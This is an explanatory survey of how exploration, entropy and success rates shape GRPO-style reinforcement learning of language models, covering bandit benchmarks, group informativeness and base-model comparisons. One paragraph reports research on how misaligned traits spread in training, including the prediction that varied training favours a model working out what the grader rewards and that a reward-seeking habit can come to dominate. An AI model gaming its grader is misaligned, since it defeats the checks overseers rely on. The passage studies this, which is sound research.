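- unusual sentences that appeared after reinforcement learning, meaning the 10 percent farthest in meaning from the base model's own sentences

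These are correlations, and the categories are rough. The search for "verify" and "check" has the same weakness as any count of marker words. Unusual sentences might well have higher entropy simply because a model is less sure of text it rarely writes. Cheng and colleagues also trained a model with a bonus for high-entropy tokens. After training, it wrote more connecting words and checking sentences, with lower entropy at both, so a model can use both more often while becoming more certain about when to use them.

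High entropy has at least three possible causes, and the formula can't distinguish them. For example, a model working on a Countdown problem has just rejected 25 + 3 + 4. If it is now evenly split between two options, the entropy is 0.69 whatever the options are. It could be choosing between approaches (starting from 30 − 25 or from 30 × 4), choosing between wordings ("So" or "Thus"), or confused about arithmetic (whether 25 × 34, which is 850, starts with 8 or 9). More randomness may help in the first case, makes no difference in the second and does harm in the third.

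Much of the high entropy at single tokens seems to come from choices of wording. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the tokens that set out a plan were in the top 30 percent by entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens were related to planning. High entropy is therefore a reasonable way to find places worth examining, but it can't reliably be used to count changes of approach.

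A better test is to stop the chain at a token, have the model finish it many times, and see whether the outcome depends on that token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this at every token of a chain and found single tokens that changed the final answer. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, *Reasoning with Sampling* found that restarting where entropy jumps led to more varied text and more distinct answers than restarting elsewhere. Testing every token takes a lot of compute, since 30 completions at each token of a 5,000-token chain come to 150,000 completions. But with fewer samples, a real fork is hard to tell from sampling noise, according to *Forking Fast* (2026). Its method reduces the compute needed by assuming that the mix of outcomes stays nearly constant over long stretches and estimating where it shifts. Tests based on the final answer still miss a fork between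 two methods that both work, so it is worth also grouping completions from the most important points by approach.

A model can have more variety at single tokens but less variety in its answers. Deng and colleagues measured the rollout branching factor, which is the number of tokens that make up the top 95 percent of probability at each step. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had more candidate tokens per step than the base model, yet its answers were less varied. Better accuracy may explain some of the drop in answer variety, since a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers.

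### Tests with a known good strategy

Nobody can calculate how much exploration a mathematics problem needs, so researchers have built small interactive tasks in which a simple program can serve as a standard for comparison. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution they could, and returned a score after each one.

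In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, it moves through a tree of 772 nodes in which some branches start well and then stagnate, while others start badly and end well. In MaxSatSearch, it sets 15 true-or-false variables to satisfy as many of 120 hidden clauses as possible. Eighty of those clauses are copies of one clause that depends on four variables. A random guess satisfies that clause one time in 16, so 48 random guesses have a 95 percent chance of satisfying it at least once.

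The standard of comparison for HillSearch is a short program that spreads 80 percent of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found so far. The table gives average scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible score.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one run | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, best of four runs of 12 queries | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
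| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

In the failed runs that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, Qwen settled near an early success and kept making small changes. Splitting the same 48 queries into four separate runs usually helped, even though a single run could have made the same queries. The model's own history seems to limit its performance, and replacing that history with regular summaries also raised Qwen's scores. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores don't indicate how well current frontier models would do. But more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored 0.77 on HillSearch with minimal reasoning and 0.58 with medium.

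*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the slot machine problem itself, with 5, 10 or 20 machines and 50 pulls. It compared them with UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated payout of machines it has rarely tried. With ten machines and a chain of thought, Gemma2-2B tried 40 percent of the machines on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65 percent. Without a chain of thought, all three tried about 25 percent. Fifty random pulls would cover more than 99 percent on average. The models mostly stopped trying new machines after about ten pulls and stayed with the best one they had found.

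The 27B model explored too little even when it could calculate which machine to try. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out UCB, calculate its values and then act on them. Its calculation gave the right machine in 87 percent of cases. Yet in 58 percent of all steps, the model calculated correctly and then chose the best machine among those it had already tried. It followed its own calculation to the best choice overall in only about 21 percent. When the models had to try every machine first, they chose well afterwards, so their weakness was in exploring rather than in using what they had learned. Reinforcement learning on the task raised the 2B model's coverage by 12 percentage points, and an extra reward for untried machines raised it further.

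Both tests show that a model can settle too early even when it sees a score after every move and has a complete list of its options. In a chain of thought it has no such scores or list, and it also needs the skill to carry out the option it picks. A model could do well at HillSearch and still know only one way to sum a series. A model that stays with its first guess within a run may also vary a lot between runs, as the split runs suggest, and this variation matters for GRPO because it samples separate rollouts. The tests are useful as a warning about early commitment, but they are poor evidence for ranking base models on mathematics.

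### Settings that change every figure

Temperature changes entropy even when the model stays the same. If two possible tokens have raw scores that differ by 2, their entropy is 0.37 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.15 at 0.6. Wang and colleagues sampled at 1, while Deng and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and discarded tokens outside the top 95 percent of probability, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Calculating entropy at a temperature of 1 for every model removes part of the problem, but the sampling temperature still affects which text the model writes and therefore which positions enter the average.

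The prompt can matter as much, especially for base models. Rahman and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama in their main comparison because the base versions did not reliably produce the required format. Incorrectly formatted answers can look like variety if each one is counted as its own group. Forcing the opening words of an answer is a stronger intervention, since those words can determine the approach before the model generates any text.

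The number of distinct approaches observed rises with the number of rollouts. If a model uses four approaches with probabilities of 75, 12.5, 6.25 and 6.25 percent, four rollouts will contain 1.9 approaches on average and sixteen will contain 3.2. The distinct-answer fraction can fall as rollouts are added, since four distinct answers give a fraction of 0.25 with 16 rollouts but 0.06 with 64. Entropy estimated from a small sample is too low on average, by about 0.1 nats for 16 rollouts over four equally likely approaches. Comparisons therefore need the same number of rollouts per problem and, if they cover only correct solutions, the same number of correct solutions.

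The token budget limits which approaches can finish. Schmied and colleagues normally allowed 256 tokens per move in training, and doubling that brought the 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. In mathematics, a case-by-case search may take several times as many tokens as an algebraic trick. Rollouts that hit the limit have no final answer, and a researcher who leaves them out will miss the slower approaches.

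## How exploration and exploitation set the success rates that training uses

A final-answer check marks each rollout right or wrong, regardless of its sentence labels, approach or entropy. A model's exploration and exploitation therefore affect the update only through how often its rollouts succeed. A few toy models with invented numbers illustrate how exploration and exploitation combine into a success rate, and what GRPO can learn at a given rate. Each toy model makes assumptions that real language models violate to some degree.

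### From approaches to a success rate

Suppose every rollout for a problem belongs to exactly one approach, the one it starts with. Write a_b for the access of approach b (the share of rollouts that start with it) and e_b for its execution (the share of those that end in a correct answer). The success rate is then

p = Σ a_b e_b,

summed over the approaches. Take the earlier problem of finding a closed form for a finite sum. A model starts with induction in 90 percent of rollouts and gets 30 percent of those right. It starts by telescoping the sum in the other 10 percent and gets 60 percent of those right. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33.

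A rollout that starts with induction but switches to telescoping halfway still counts under induction, so a successful switch raises induction's execution. Exploration therefore affects the sum through both access, when rollouts try different strategies, and execution, when a single rollout switches strategy.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on the same split. Its idealised model first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then writes an answer using that strategy. Real models don't choose a strategy this cleanly, and because all their strategies share the same weights, training on one can change the others.

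The model in the example could reach a success rate of 0.60 in two ways. It could always use telescoping, which takes no new skill, or it could learn to finish induction correctly 60 percent of the time. The success rate alone doesn't show which of these is possible for the model. It also barely reflects approaches that the model almost never tries, even those it executes well. An approach with an access of 0.0001 and an execution of 0.95 adds only about 0.0001 to p.

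### Searching within one chain

In Countdown, a model often tries one combination after another until something works. Suppose each attempt is right with probability q, the model recognises a right attempt with probability v, and it never accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then ends the search successfully with probability qv. If the attempts are independent, all m of them fail with probability (1 − qv)^m, so

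p = 1 − (1 − qv)^m.

With q = 0.1 and six attempts, p is 0.47 if the model recognises every right attempt and 0.26 if it recognises half of them. The amount of exploration is the same in both cases.

The token budget limits m. If each attempt takes 500 tokens, the success rates are as follows.

| Token budget | Attempts that fit | p with v = 1 | p with v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
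| 3,000 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Gandhi and colleagues used the first budget for Countdown, and Cheng and colleagues used the last for training on mathematics. If the budget ends the search after two attempts, a model that searches well can look almost as weak as one that searches badly.

Checking uses tokens too. Suppose careful checks raise v from 0.5 to 1 but lengthen each attempt from 500 to 700 tokens. Only four attempts then fit into 3,000 tokens instead of six, but p still rises from 0.26 to 0.34. With other numbers, the longer checks could lower p.

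The formula overestimates success rates for two reasons. First, models sometimes accept wrong attempts. If the model with v = 1 also accepts a tenth of its wrong attempts, its success rate after six attempts falls from 0.47 to 0.38. More attempts cannot raise it above 0.53, because the longer the model searches, the more likely it is to have already accepted a wrong answer. Second, attempts are rarely independent. Six variations on one mistaken idea may be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

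A budget can also lower the success rate of an approach that involves no search. If a model completes a long case analysis correctly 60 percent of the time but half of those solutions run past the limit, its effective execution rate is 0.30. Training can raise p just by shortening the working, and some of the measured gains from reinforcement learning come from finishing within the limit.

### When a group is informative

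If the G rollouts in a group are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of an informative group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

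The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 95 percent of the time is as unhelpful as one it solves 5 percent of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses the formula to define medium difficulty as a success rate from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes at least 80 percent of groups of eight informative.

Many problems in real training sets fall outside that range. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sampled eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B, before further training, for each of 37,970 mathematics problems. The model got either none or all eight right on 51.4 percent of the problems. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of these uninformative cases at 44 percent for groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

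A faulty checker can make a group look informative when it isn't. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) analyzes a checker that reverses 2 percent of its verdicts at random. In a group of eight correct rollouts, this checker marks at least one wrong 15 percent of the time, and the update then makes a correct solution less likely. The same errors do more harm on very hard problems. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the checker reports a false success 15 percent of the time, whereas at a success rate of 0.01 a group contains a real success only 8 percent of the time. Apparent progress on the hardest problems in a training set is therefore a good reason to read the answers marked correct.

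Informative groups also differ in how strongly they change the model. A reward is 0 or 1, so its square equals itself and its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and it falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.01. Bay and Yearick show how this spread enters the update. If k of the G rollouts are correct, GRPO's update for that problem, before clipping and other penalties, is exactly

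g = σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

Here s₊ is the average direction to move the weights to make the correct rollouts more likely, s₋ is the same average for the wrong rollouts, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With four successes in eight rollouts, σ is 0.50, and with one in eight, it is 0.33. A single success therefore produces an update about two thirds as large as four successes do, if the difference between s₊ and s₋ is the same size in both cases.

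This relatively high weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a lone success among eight attempts an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which makes its update proportional to σ², so the group with one success counts 44 percent as much as the evenly split one. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, the easiest and hardest problems contribute 24.7 percent of the total gradient with the division and 13.9 percent without it. This is a reason to keep the division if the goal is for a model to learn from rare successes, although the division also magnifies a rare mistake by the checker.

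### Two base models with the same average

Suppose two base models both have a pass@1 of 0.25. The first solves half the problems with probability 0.5 and never solves the rest. The second solves each problem with probability 0.25. With groups of eight, about 50 percent of the first model's groups are informative, compared with 90 percent of the second's.

Differences in exploration could produce these figures. The first model might use one approach on every problem, which suits half of them and which it carries out correctly half the time. The second might choose with equal probability among four approaches, exactly one of which works on any given problem, and make no errors when it picks the right one. The first model explores less and executes less well, but its average success rate is the same because its one approach works on so many problems.

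Pass@8 separates the two models, at 0.50 and 0.90. In general, the expected share of informative groups equals pass@G minus the average of p^G, the chance that all G rollouts succeed. Both parts can come from one set of samples. With n rollouts per problem, of which c are correct, the estimate for a problem is

1 − C(n − c, G) / C(n, G) − C(c, G) / C(n, G),

which is the pass@k estimator with one more term. Anyone who has already sampled 16 or more rollouts per problem can calculate it without generating anything else.

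The two models also have different ceilings. If training could only make existing solutions more likely on each problem, the first model could reach at most 0.5 and the second could reach 1. This is a strong assumption, because what a model learns on one problem can raise its success rate on another. But Koyluoglu notes that no way of choosing problems can create a gradient where p is zero, so improvement on those problems has to come from elsewhere.

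It is hard to establish that p is zero. A model with a success rate of 0.01 fails 64 times in a row 53 percent of the time, and 64 failures are compatible with any rate up to about 4.6 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) chose programming tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had failed 64 times out of 64, and fine-tuned the model on its own written explanations of its attempts. After 40 updates, it solved two of the tasks at rates of 1.75 and 3.29 percent. Explanations can give a model something to learn from when every reward is zero, which GRPO's rewards can't. But a model that had always succeeded 1.75 percent of the time would fail all 64 first attempts about a third of the time, so the initial failures don't establish that the two tasks were out of reach before fine-tuning.

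### How an update changes the choice of approach

GRPO is a policy-gradient method. Lambert explains that in these methods, the score of a sampled output determines how much the update raises or lowers that output's probability. Applying this rule to the choice between approaches shows which ones become more likely.

Give each approach a raw score θ_b and let a softmax turn the scores into access probabilities. Assume for now that execution stays fixed. Raising θ_b by a small amount changes a_b at the rate a_b(1 − a_b) and changes every other a_c at the rate −a_c a_b. Multiplying each of these by its execution and adding them up gives the effect on the success rate:

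∂p/∂θ_b = a_b e_b − a_b Σ a_c e_c = a_b (e_b − p).

Training makes the model use an approach more often if that approach has a higher success rate than the model's current average. The increase is proportional to how often the model already uses the approach.

For the finite-sum example, p is 0.33. The gradient for induction is 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.33) = −0.027, and for telescoping it is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.33) = +0.027. Training moves the model towards telescoping, the better approach, but slowly. If the model used both equally often, the gradient for telescoping would be 0.075. The shift is much slower when the better approach starts out rare. If training follows this average gradient, telescoping takes about eight times as long to reach half of all rollouts when it starts at 1 percent as when it starts at 10 percent.

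Real training computes its updates from sampled groups of rollouts, not from the average gradient, and these groups often contain no success from the better approach. A rollout has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 chance of telescoping the sum correctly, so a group of eight contains at least one such success only 39 percent of the time (1 − 0.94^8). A group contains at least one success by induction, the worse approach, 92 percent of the time.

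The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so in this model the push on an approach's raw score is simply the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that used it. Groups of eight then fall into three cases:

- In 43 percent, no rollout telescopes. All the advantages belong to induction and cancel out, so access does not change, though the model may get better at induction.
- In 18 percent, the model telescopes at least once and fails every time. If induction succeeds in the same group, the update makes telescoping less likely even though it is the better approach.
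- In 39 percent, telescoping succeeds at least once, and its access usually rises.

The third case outweighs the second on average, but in a short run with few groups per problem, the second could easily outweigh the third. The model also practices induction nine times as often as telescoping. If practice improves execution, induction's success rate may overtake telescoping's before telescoping becomes common, and the gradient on access would then change sign.

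### Why equally good approaches can vanish

If the two approaches have the same execution, e_b equals p for both, and the average gradient on access is zero. This is true whether the split between them is even or 99 to 1, so the average update does not favour keeping both.

Individual groups still shift access by chance. Suppose four of eight rollouts use induction and three of them succeed, while the other four use telescoping and one succeeds. With a group mean of 0.5, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so the advantages add up to +2 for induction and −2 for telescoping. The model becomes more likely to use induction because of luck, and it draws the next group from the altered probabilities. Later luck may reverse the shift, but nothing pulls the model back towards an even split. Once access reaches 99 to 1, 92 percent of groups of eight contain only the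 common approach and leave access unchanged. The rarer approach doesn't disappear completely in this idealised model, but a real run can easily end before chance brings it back. Biologists call this process genetic drift when one of two equally fit gene variants takes over a small population.

Larger groups and smaller learning rates weaken the drift, since luck averages out over more rollouts per unit of change. They don't prevent a second effect, which occurs even without luck. Suppose a model has two valid approaches with access 0.3 and 0.1, both of which it executes perfectly, and a useless one with access 0.6. The success rate is 0.4, and the gradients for the valid approaches are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Both grow at the expense of the useless one, but the raw score of the more common approach rises three times as fast. The AI safety group Geodesic calls such dynamics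 "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for their two-stage model. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model (a KL penalty), the trained model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most probable at the beginning. With even a very small KL penalty, training still concentrates on the strategies with the most support in the training problems, but it keeps the starting model's relative preferences among them. The proof assumes that the training problems are unrelated to each other in the model's internal features, so it indicates a tendency and can't be used to predict how far a given run will narrow. The result still suggests measuring a base model's second and third choices of approach before training, since those are the ones training could remove.

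### How other traits spread

The derivation applies to any trait b of a rollout, not just an approach. The trait could be backtracking, a phrase or a habit of checking small cases. If a share π of the rollouts for a problem has the trait, and those rollouts succeed at rate e, the push on the trait is π(e − p). This is also the covariance between having the trait and getting the reward, so a trait that merely accompanies success spreads in the same way as one that causes it.

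Li, Fan and colleagues found the link between exploration and wrong answers across problems of mixed difficulty, but GRPO compares rollouts only within one problem. Training could therefore increase backtracking even if it is most common in wrong answers overall, as long as rollouts that backtrack do better than the other rollouts for the same problem.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies almost the same formula to a large training run. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its prevalence times its mean advantage, with one learning constant that the developers fitted on a single run. They found that this formula predicted changes in alignment-relevant behaviours more accurately than prevalence alone.

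*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more general treatment. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The account is mainly meant to find out what makes misaligned traits spread, and the team checked it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar conclusion, that a reward-seeking habit can start out rarer and still win if the training is diverse enough.

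This is likely because training reinforces a trick for one kind of problem only when that kind comes up, but reinforces a general habit on every kind. The same should hold for useful general habits such as backtracking. If so, a mixed set of training problems would strengthen a base model's weak but general search habits more than a large set of one kind would, although neither work tested this.

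### Larger groups, filters and curricula

The person running the training can't easily change a model's success rates, but can change which problems the model works on and how many rollouts each problem gets.

**Larger groups** are more likely to include rare successes. In the finite-sum example, going from 8 to 32 rollouts raises the chance that a group contains a success by the better approach from 39 to 86 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate how many rollouts a problem needs before its average update reaches 95 percent of what an unlimited group would give. A problem with a success rate of 0.5 needs 11, and one with a rate of 0.05 needs 69, so a single group size that suits problems of middling difficulty is too small for hard ones.

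Larger groups take proportionally more compute, but the chance that a group is informative rises less than proportionally. At a success rate of 0.01, one group of 64 is informative 47 percent of the time, while spending the same 64 rollouts on eight such problems, each with a group of eight, gives 0.62 informative groups on average. However, small groups give poor estimates of how rare a success is. If the true success rate is 1 percent and one rollout in eight succeeds, the estimated rate is 12.5 percent, and the success gets an advantage of 2.65 when the true rate would justify about 10. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base by sampling 128 rollouts for each of a set of problems on which one rollout in eight had been correct. The success rate was below one in eight on 24 of 50 problems from the MATH dataset and 15 of 50 from another set.

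DAPO, the GRPO variant that Wang and colleagues used for their forking-token experiments, **drops uninformative groups**. It generates rollouts for more problems than it needs, discards the groups in which all rewards are equal, and continues until the batch is full. The number of rollouts it needs is the batch size divided by the share of groups that are informative. For the two base models with a pass@1 of 0.25, DAPO generates about 2 rollouts for each one it uses with the first model and about 1.1 with the second. To reach the same accuracy in Koyluoglu's experiments, DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts as a method that chose problems in advance, which is close to what one would expect if about half the groups were uninformative.

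Filtering problems once before training takes less compute than choosing them continuously, but any problem removed by mistake stays out. A filter that removes every problem with no success in eight tries will remove a problem with a success rate of 0.05 about 66 percent of the time, even though that problem might soon have become useful. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20 percent of the questions went from uninformative to informative during training. In Koyluoglu's own comparison, choosing problems once recovered between half and two thirds of the gain from choosing them continuously.

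A curriculum changes which problems a model trains on as it improves, and Yang and colleagues count curricula among the forms of exploration. Koyluoglu's version treats the choice of problems like a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight initial attempts were correct. For each bin, it estimates how much the rewards currently vary and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To fill each place in the batch, it draws a random value from every bin's estimate and takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. The estimates for bins it hasn't used for a while become more uncertain, so it occasionally tries those bins again. Training with random problems raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 37.5 to 41.6 percent at best, and the curriculum raised it to 42.9 percent.

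The paper's claim that this gain needs no extra rollouts is true only once training has begun. Sorting the problems beforehand took eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems, or about 304,000 rollouts, while the largest training run used 32,000. The sorting is worthwhile if many runs share it, as they did here, but for a single run it would use far more rollouts than it saves. *ThinkPrior* (2026) tries to avoid this by estimating difficulty before any rollouts.

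A curriculum of this kind also does little for the hardest problems. Koyluoglu found that it increased the share of problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts, mostly among those of medium difficulty. This should happen when a curriculum favors problems with varied rewards, because the model already solves those problems some of the time. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and test performance, across checkpoints of two GRPO variants. Weaker models also fail on more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that those problems hindered training.

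A trainer can get some reward from problems that the model almost never solves by making them easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the rollout with part of a reference solution and adjusts the length of that part until the model succeeds at a target rate. On the paper's hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made many of the others usable for training. The method needs a written solution for each problem. Also, the model practises finishing an approach it has been given, and may still not start that approach on its own.

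## How base models differ under the same reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical settings. Both started with similarly low scores, but by the end Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent. The arithmetic of success rates shows how such a gap can arise, but not which property of the base models causes it. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning habits that Qwen had and Llama lacked. Later experiments on more models support part of that explanation, but also show that a base model's apparent habits depend heavily on the prompt and even on the first two tokens of the answer.

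### Two small models on one game

The training ran for 250 steps with PPO and four rollouts per puzzle. Half the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Gandhi and colleagues chose PPO because it was more stable than GRPO across settings, although they saw roughly similar performance with other algorithms.

Qwen's scores began to climb around step 30, when its answers also became much longer. It verified its work and backtracked more often as its scores rose. Llama did little of either at any point in training.

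Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already produced all four behaviours (backtracking, verification, subgoal setting and backward chaining) at substantially higher rates than Llama-3.2-3B. Its rates were also higher than those of Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The larger Llama generally showed more of these behaviours than the smaller one but still rarely backtracked, so increasing model size does not reliably produce all four.

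### Giving Llama the missing habits

Qwen and Llama differ in far more than these four behaviours, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours directly and repeated the training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles in a prescribed style, for example with backtracking but no verification. In a step they call priming, they fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of these solutions before reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text from the OpenWebMath collection.

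| What Llama-3.2-3B trained on before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30 percent |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains, matching or exceeding Qwen at best |
| Only wrong solutions, with all four behaviours | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty chains of thought | About 30–35 percent |
| Placeholder text as long as the real solutions | About 30–35 percent |
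| Web mathematics rich in the four behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Web mathematics with few of them | Limited gains |

The results with placeholder text show that Llama needed more than practice at writing longer answers, and those with wrong solutions show that it didn't need to see correct answers. Empty chains of thought harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it already had.

After priming with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming examples combined it only with backtracking. One would expect this if a behaviour spreads only when rollouts containing it do better than the model's other rollouts for the same puzzle.

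Every set of real solutions in the priming experiment included backtracking, so we can't tell whether verification alone would have been enough. The controls also contained no arithmetic, whereas even the wrong solutions gave Llama examples of working through one combination of numbers after another. A stricter control would have used solutions of the same length that tried many combinations without ever commenting on a failure.

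The web-text experiment has a better control. Qwen-2.5-32B sorted the documents by whether they contained the behaviours, then rewrote both sets as a question, a line of thought and an answer, so both had the same format, had the same amount of text and came from the same model. But because that model was from the Qwen family, and had explicit instructions to include the behaviours in the behaviour-rich set, Llama may have picked up other features of how Qwen models search. The experiment still shows that a small amount of text can close the gap, which is useful for anyone considering mid-training instead of a different base model.

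Adding search habits removed Llama-3.2-3B's shortfall on Countdown, which shows that a shortage of these habits had held it back. But a comparison of two small models on one game can't show that every model needs them or that they matter as much elsewhere. Countdown rewards trial and error unusually well. Each step combines two numbers in one of six ways (a sum, a product, two differences or two quotients), so there are at most 108 ways to combine three numbers and 3,888 ways to combine four. A model that keeps trying and detects failures will often succeed. A geometry problem has no such short list of options, and a model that hasn't learned the relevant theorem can keep backtracking without ever solving it.

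### Ten base models and one recipe

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same simple recipe to ten base models. It used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem on about 8,000 problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, and rewarded only correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. GPT-4o judged how many answers to olympiad problems contained each behaviour. The list of behaviours included enumeration (going through cases one by one) instead of backward chaining.

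| Base model | Before | After | Gain | Change in behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 13.3 | Rare throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | 11.4 | Enumeration and verification up 3–4 times |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | 17.9 | Enumeration and verification up 3–4 times |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | 22.0 | Verification and backtracking from near 0 to about 50% |
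| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | 8.8 | Subgoal setting up 4–5 times |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | 17.6 | Subgoal setting up 4–5 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | 14.9 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | 13.6 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | 16.0 | Common from the start, little change |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | 22.3 | – |

Mistral-Small-24B is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a model needs these habits before training. It almost never verified or backtracked beforehand, yet it acquired both habits during training and had one of the two largest gains. But even a rare habit may appear often enough for a model to learn from it. One pass over 8,000 problems with eight rollouts each produces 64,000 rollouts, so a habit that appears in one rollout in a thousand appears 64 times. If those rollouts succeed more often than the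 others, training can build on them. A low starting rate would then mainly delay the habit rather than prevent it, and in a short run like the 250 steps on Countdown, the model would seem unable to learn a habit that it only needed more training to acquire.

The gains also don't closely match the changes in behaviours. Qwen-2.5-7B improved more than Llama-3.1-8B, although its behaviours barely changed. In the weakest models, much of the improvement came from easy problems. Mistral-7B-v0.1 rose from 21.2 to 75.0 percent on GSM8K, which accounts for two thirds of its average gain, but in a single run it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems either before or after training. Its answers sometimes ran on into gibberish in several languages until they hit the length limit, so longer answers didn't indicate more exploration.

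In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, the best difficulty for training problems depended on the base model. Mistral-7B-v0.1 did worse as the problems got harder, and its training collapsed on the hardest set, while Qwen-2.5-7B did worse as the problems got easier. This is probably because a group of rollouts is informative only when some succeed and others fail. Mistral would fail nearly every rollout on hard problems, and Qwen would succeed on nearly every rollout on easy ones. Comparing the two models after training both on the hard set would therefore make Mistral look incapable of learning, even though those problems gave it little to learn from.

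A strict format rule can have a similar effect. When Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to any answer outside the required box, Llama-3.1-8B wrote increasingly long answers without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Llama often got the format wrong at first, so the rule also penalized correct reasoning. Even Qwen-2.5-7B, which could follow the format from the start, did worse late in training.

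The measured gains call for some caution because the test conditions varied. On most tests, Zeng and colleagues scored base models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, but sampled from the trained models at a temperature of 1. They also used simpler prompts for models that followed instructions poorly. That is sensible for training, but it means that the scores before training come from different prompts for different models.

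### The prompt changes the base model's score

Without a prompt template, a base model may respond to a question by writing more questions instead of an answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the template matters. They gave six base models 500 MATH problems with no template, with the template DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, and with the chat format of Qwen's mathematics models. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every question without one.

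The template also had a large effect on accuracy. These are the scores of two Qwen base models with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Average of five tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
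| No template | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

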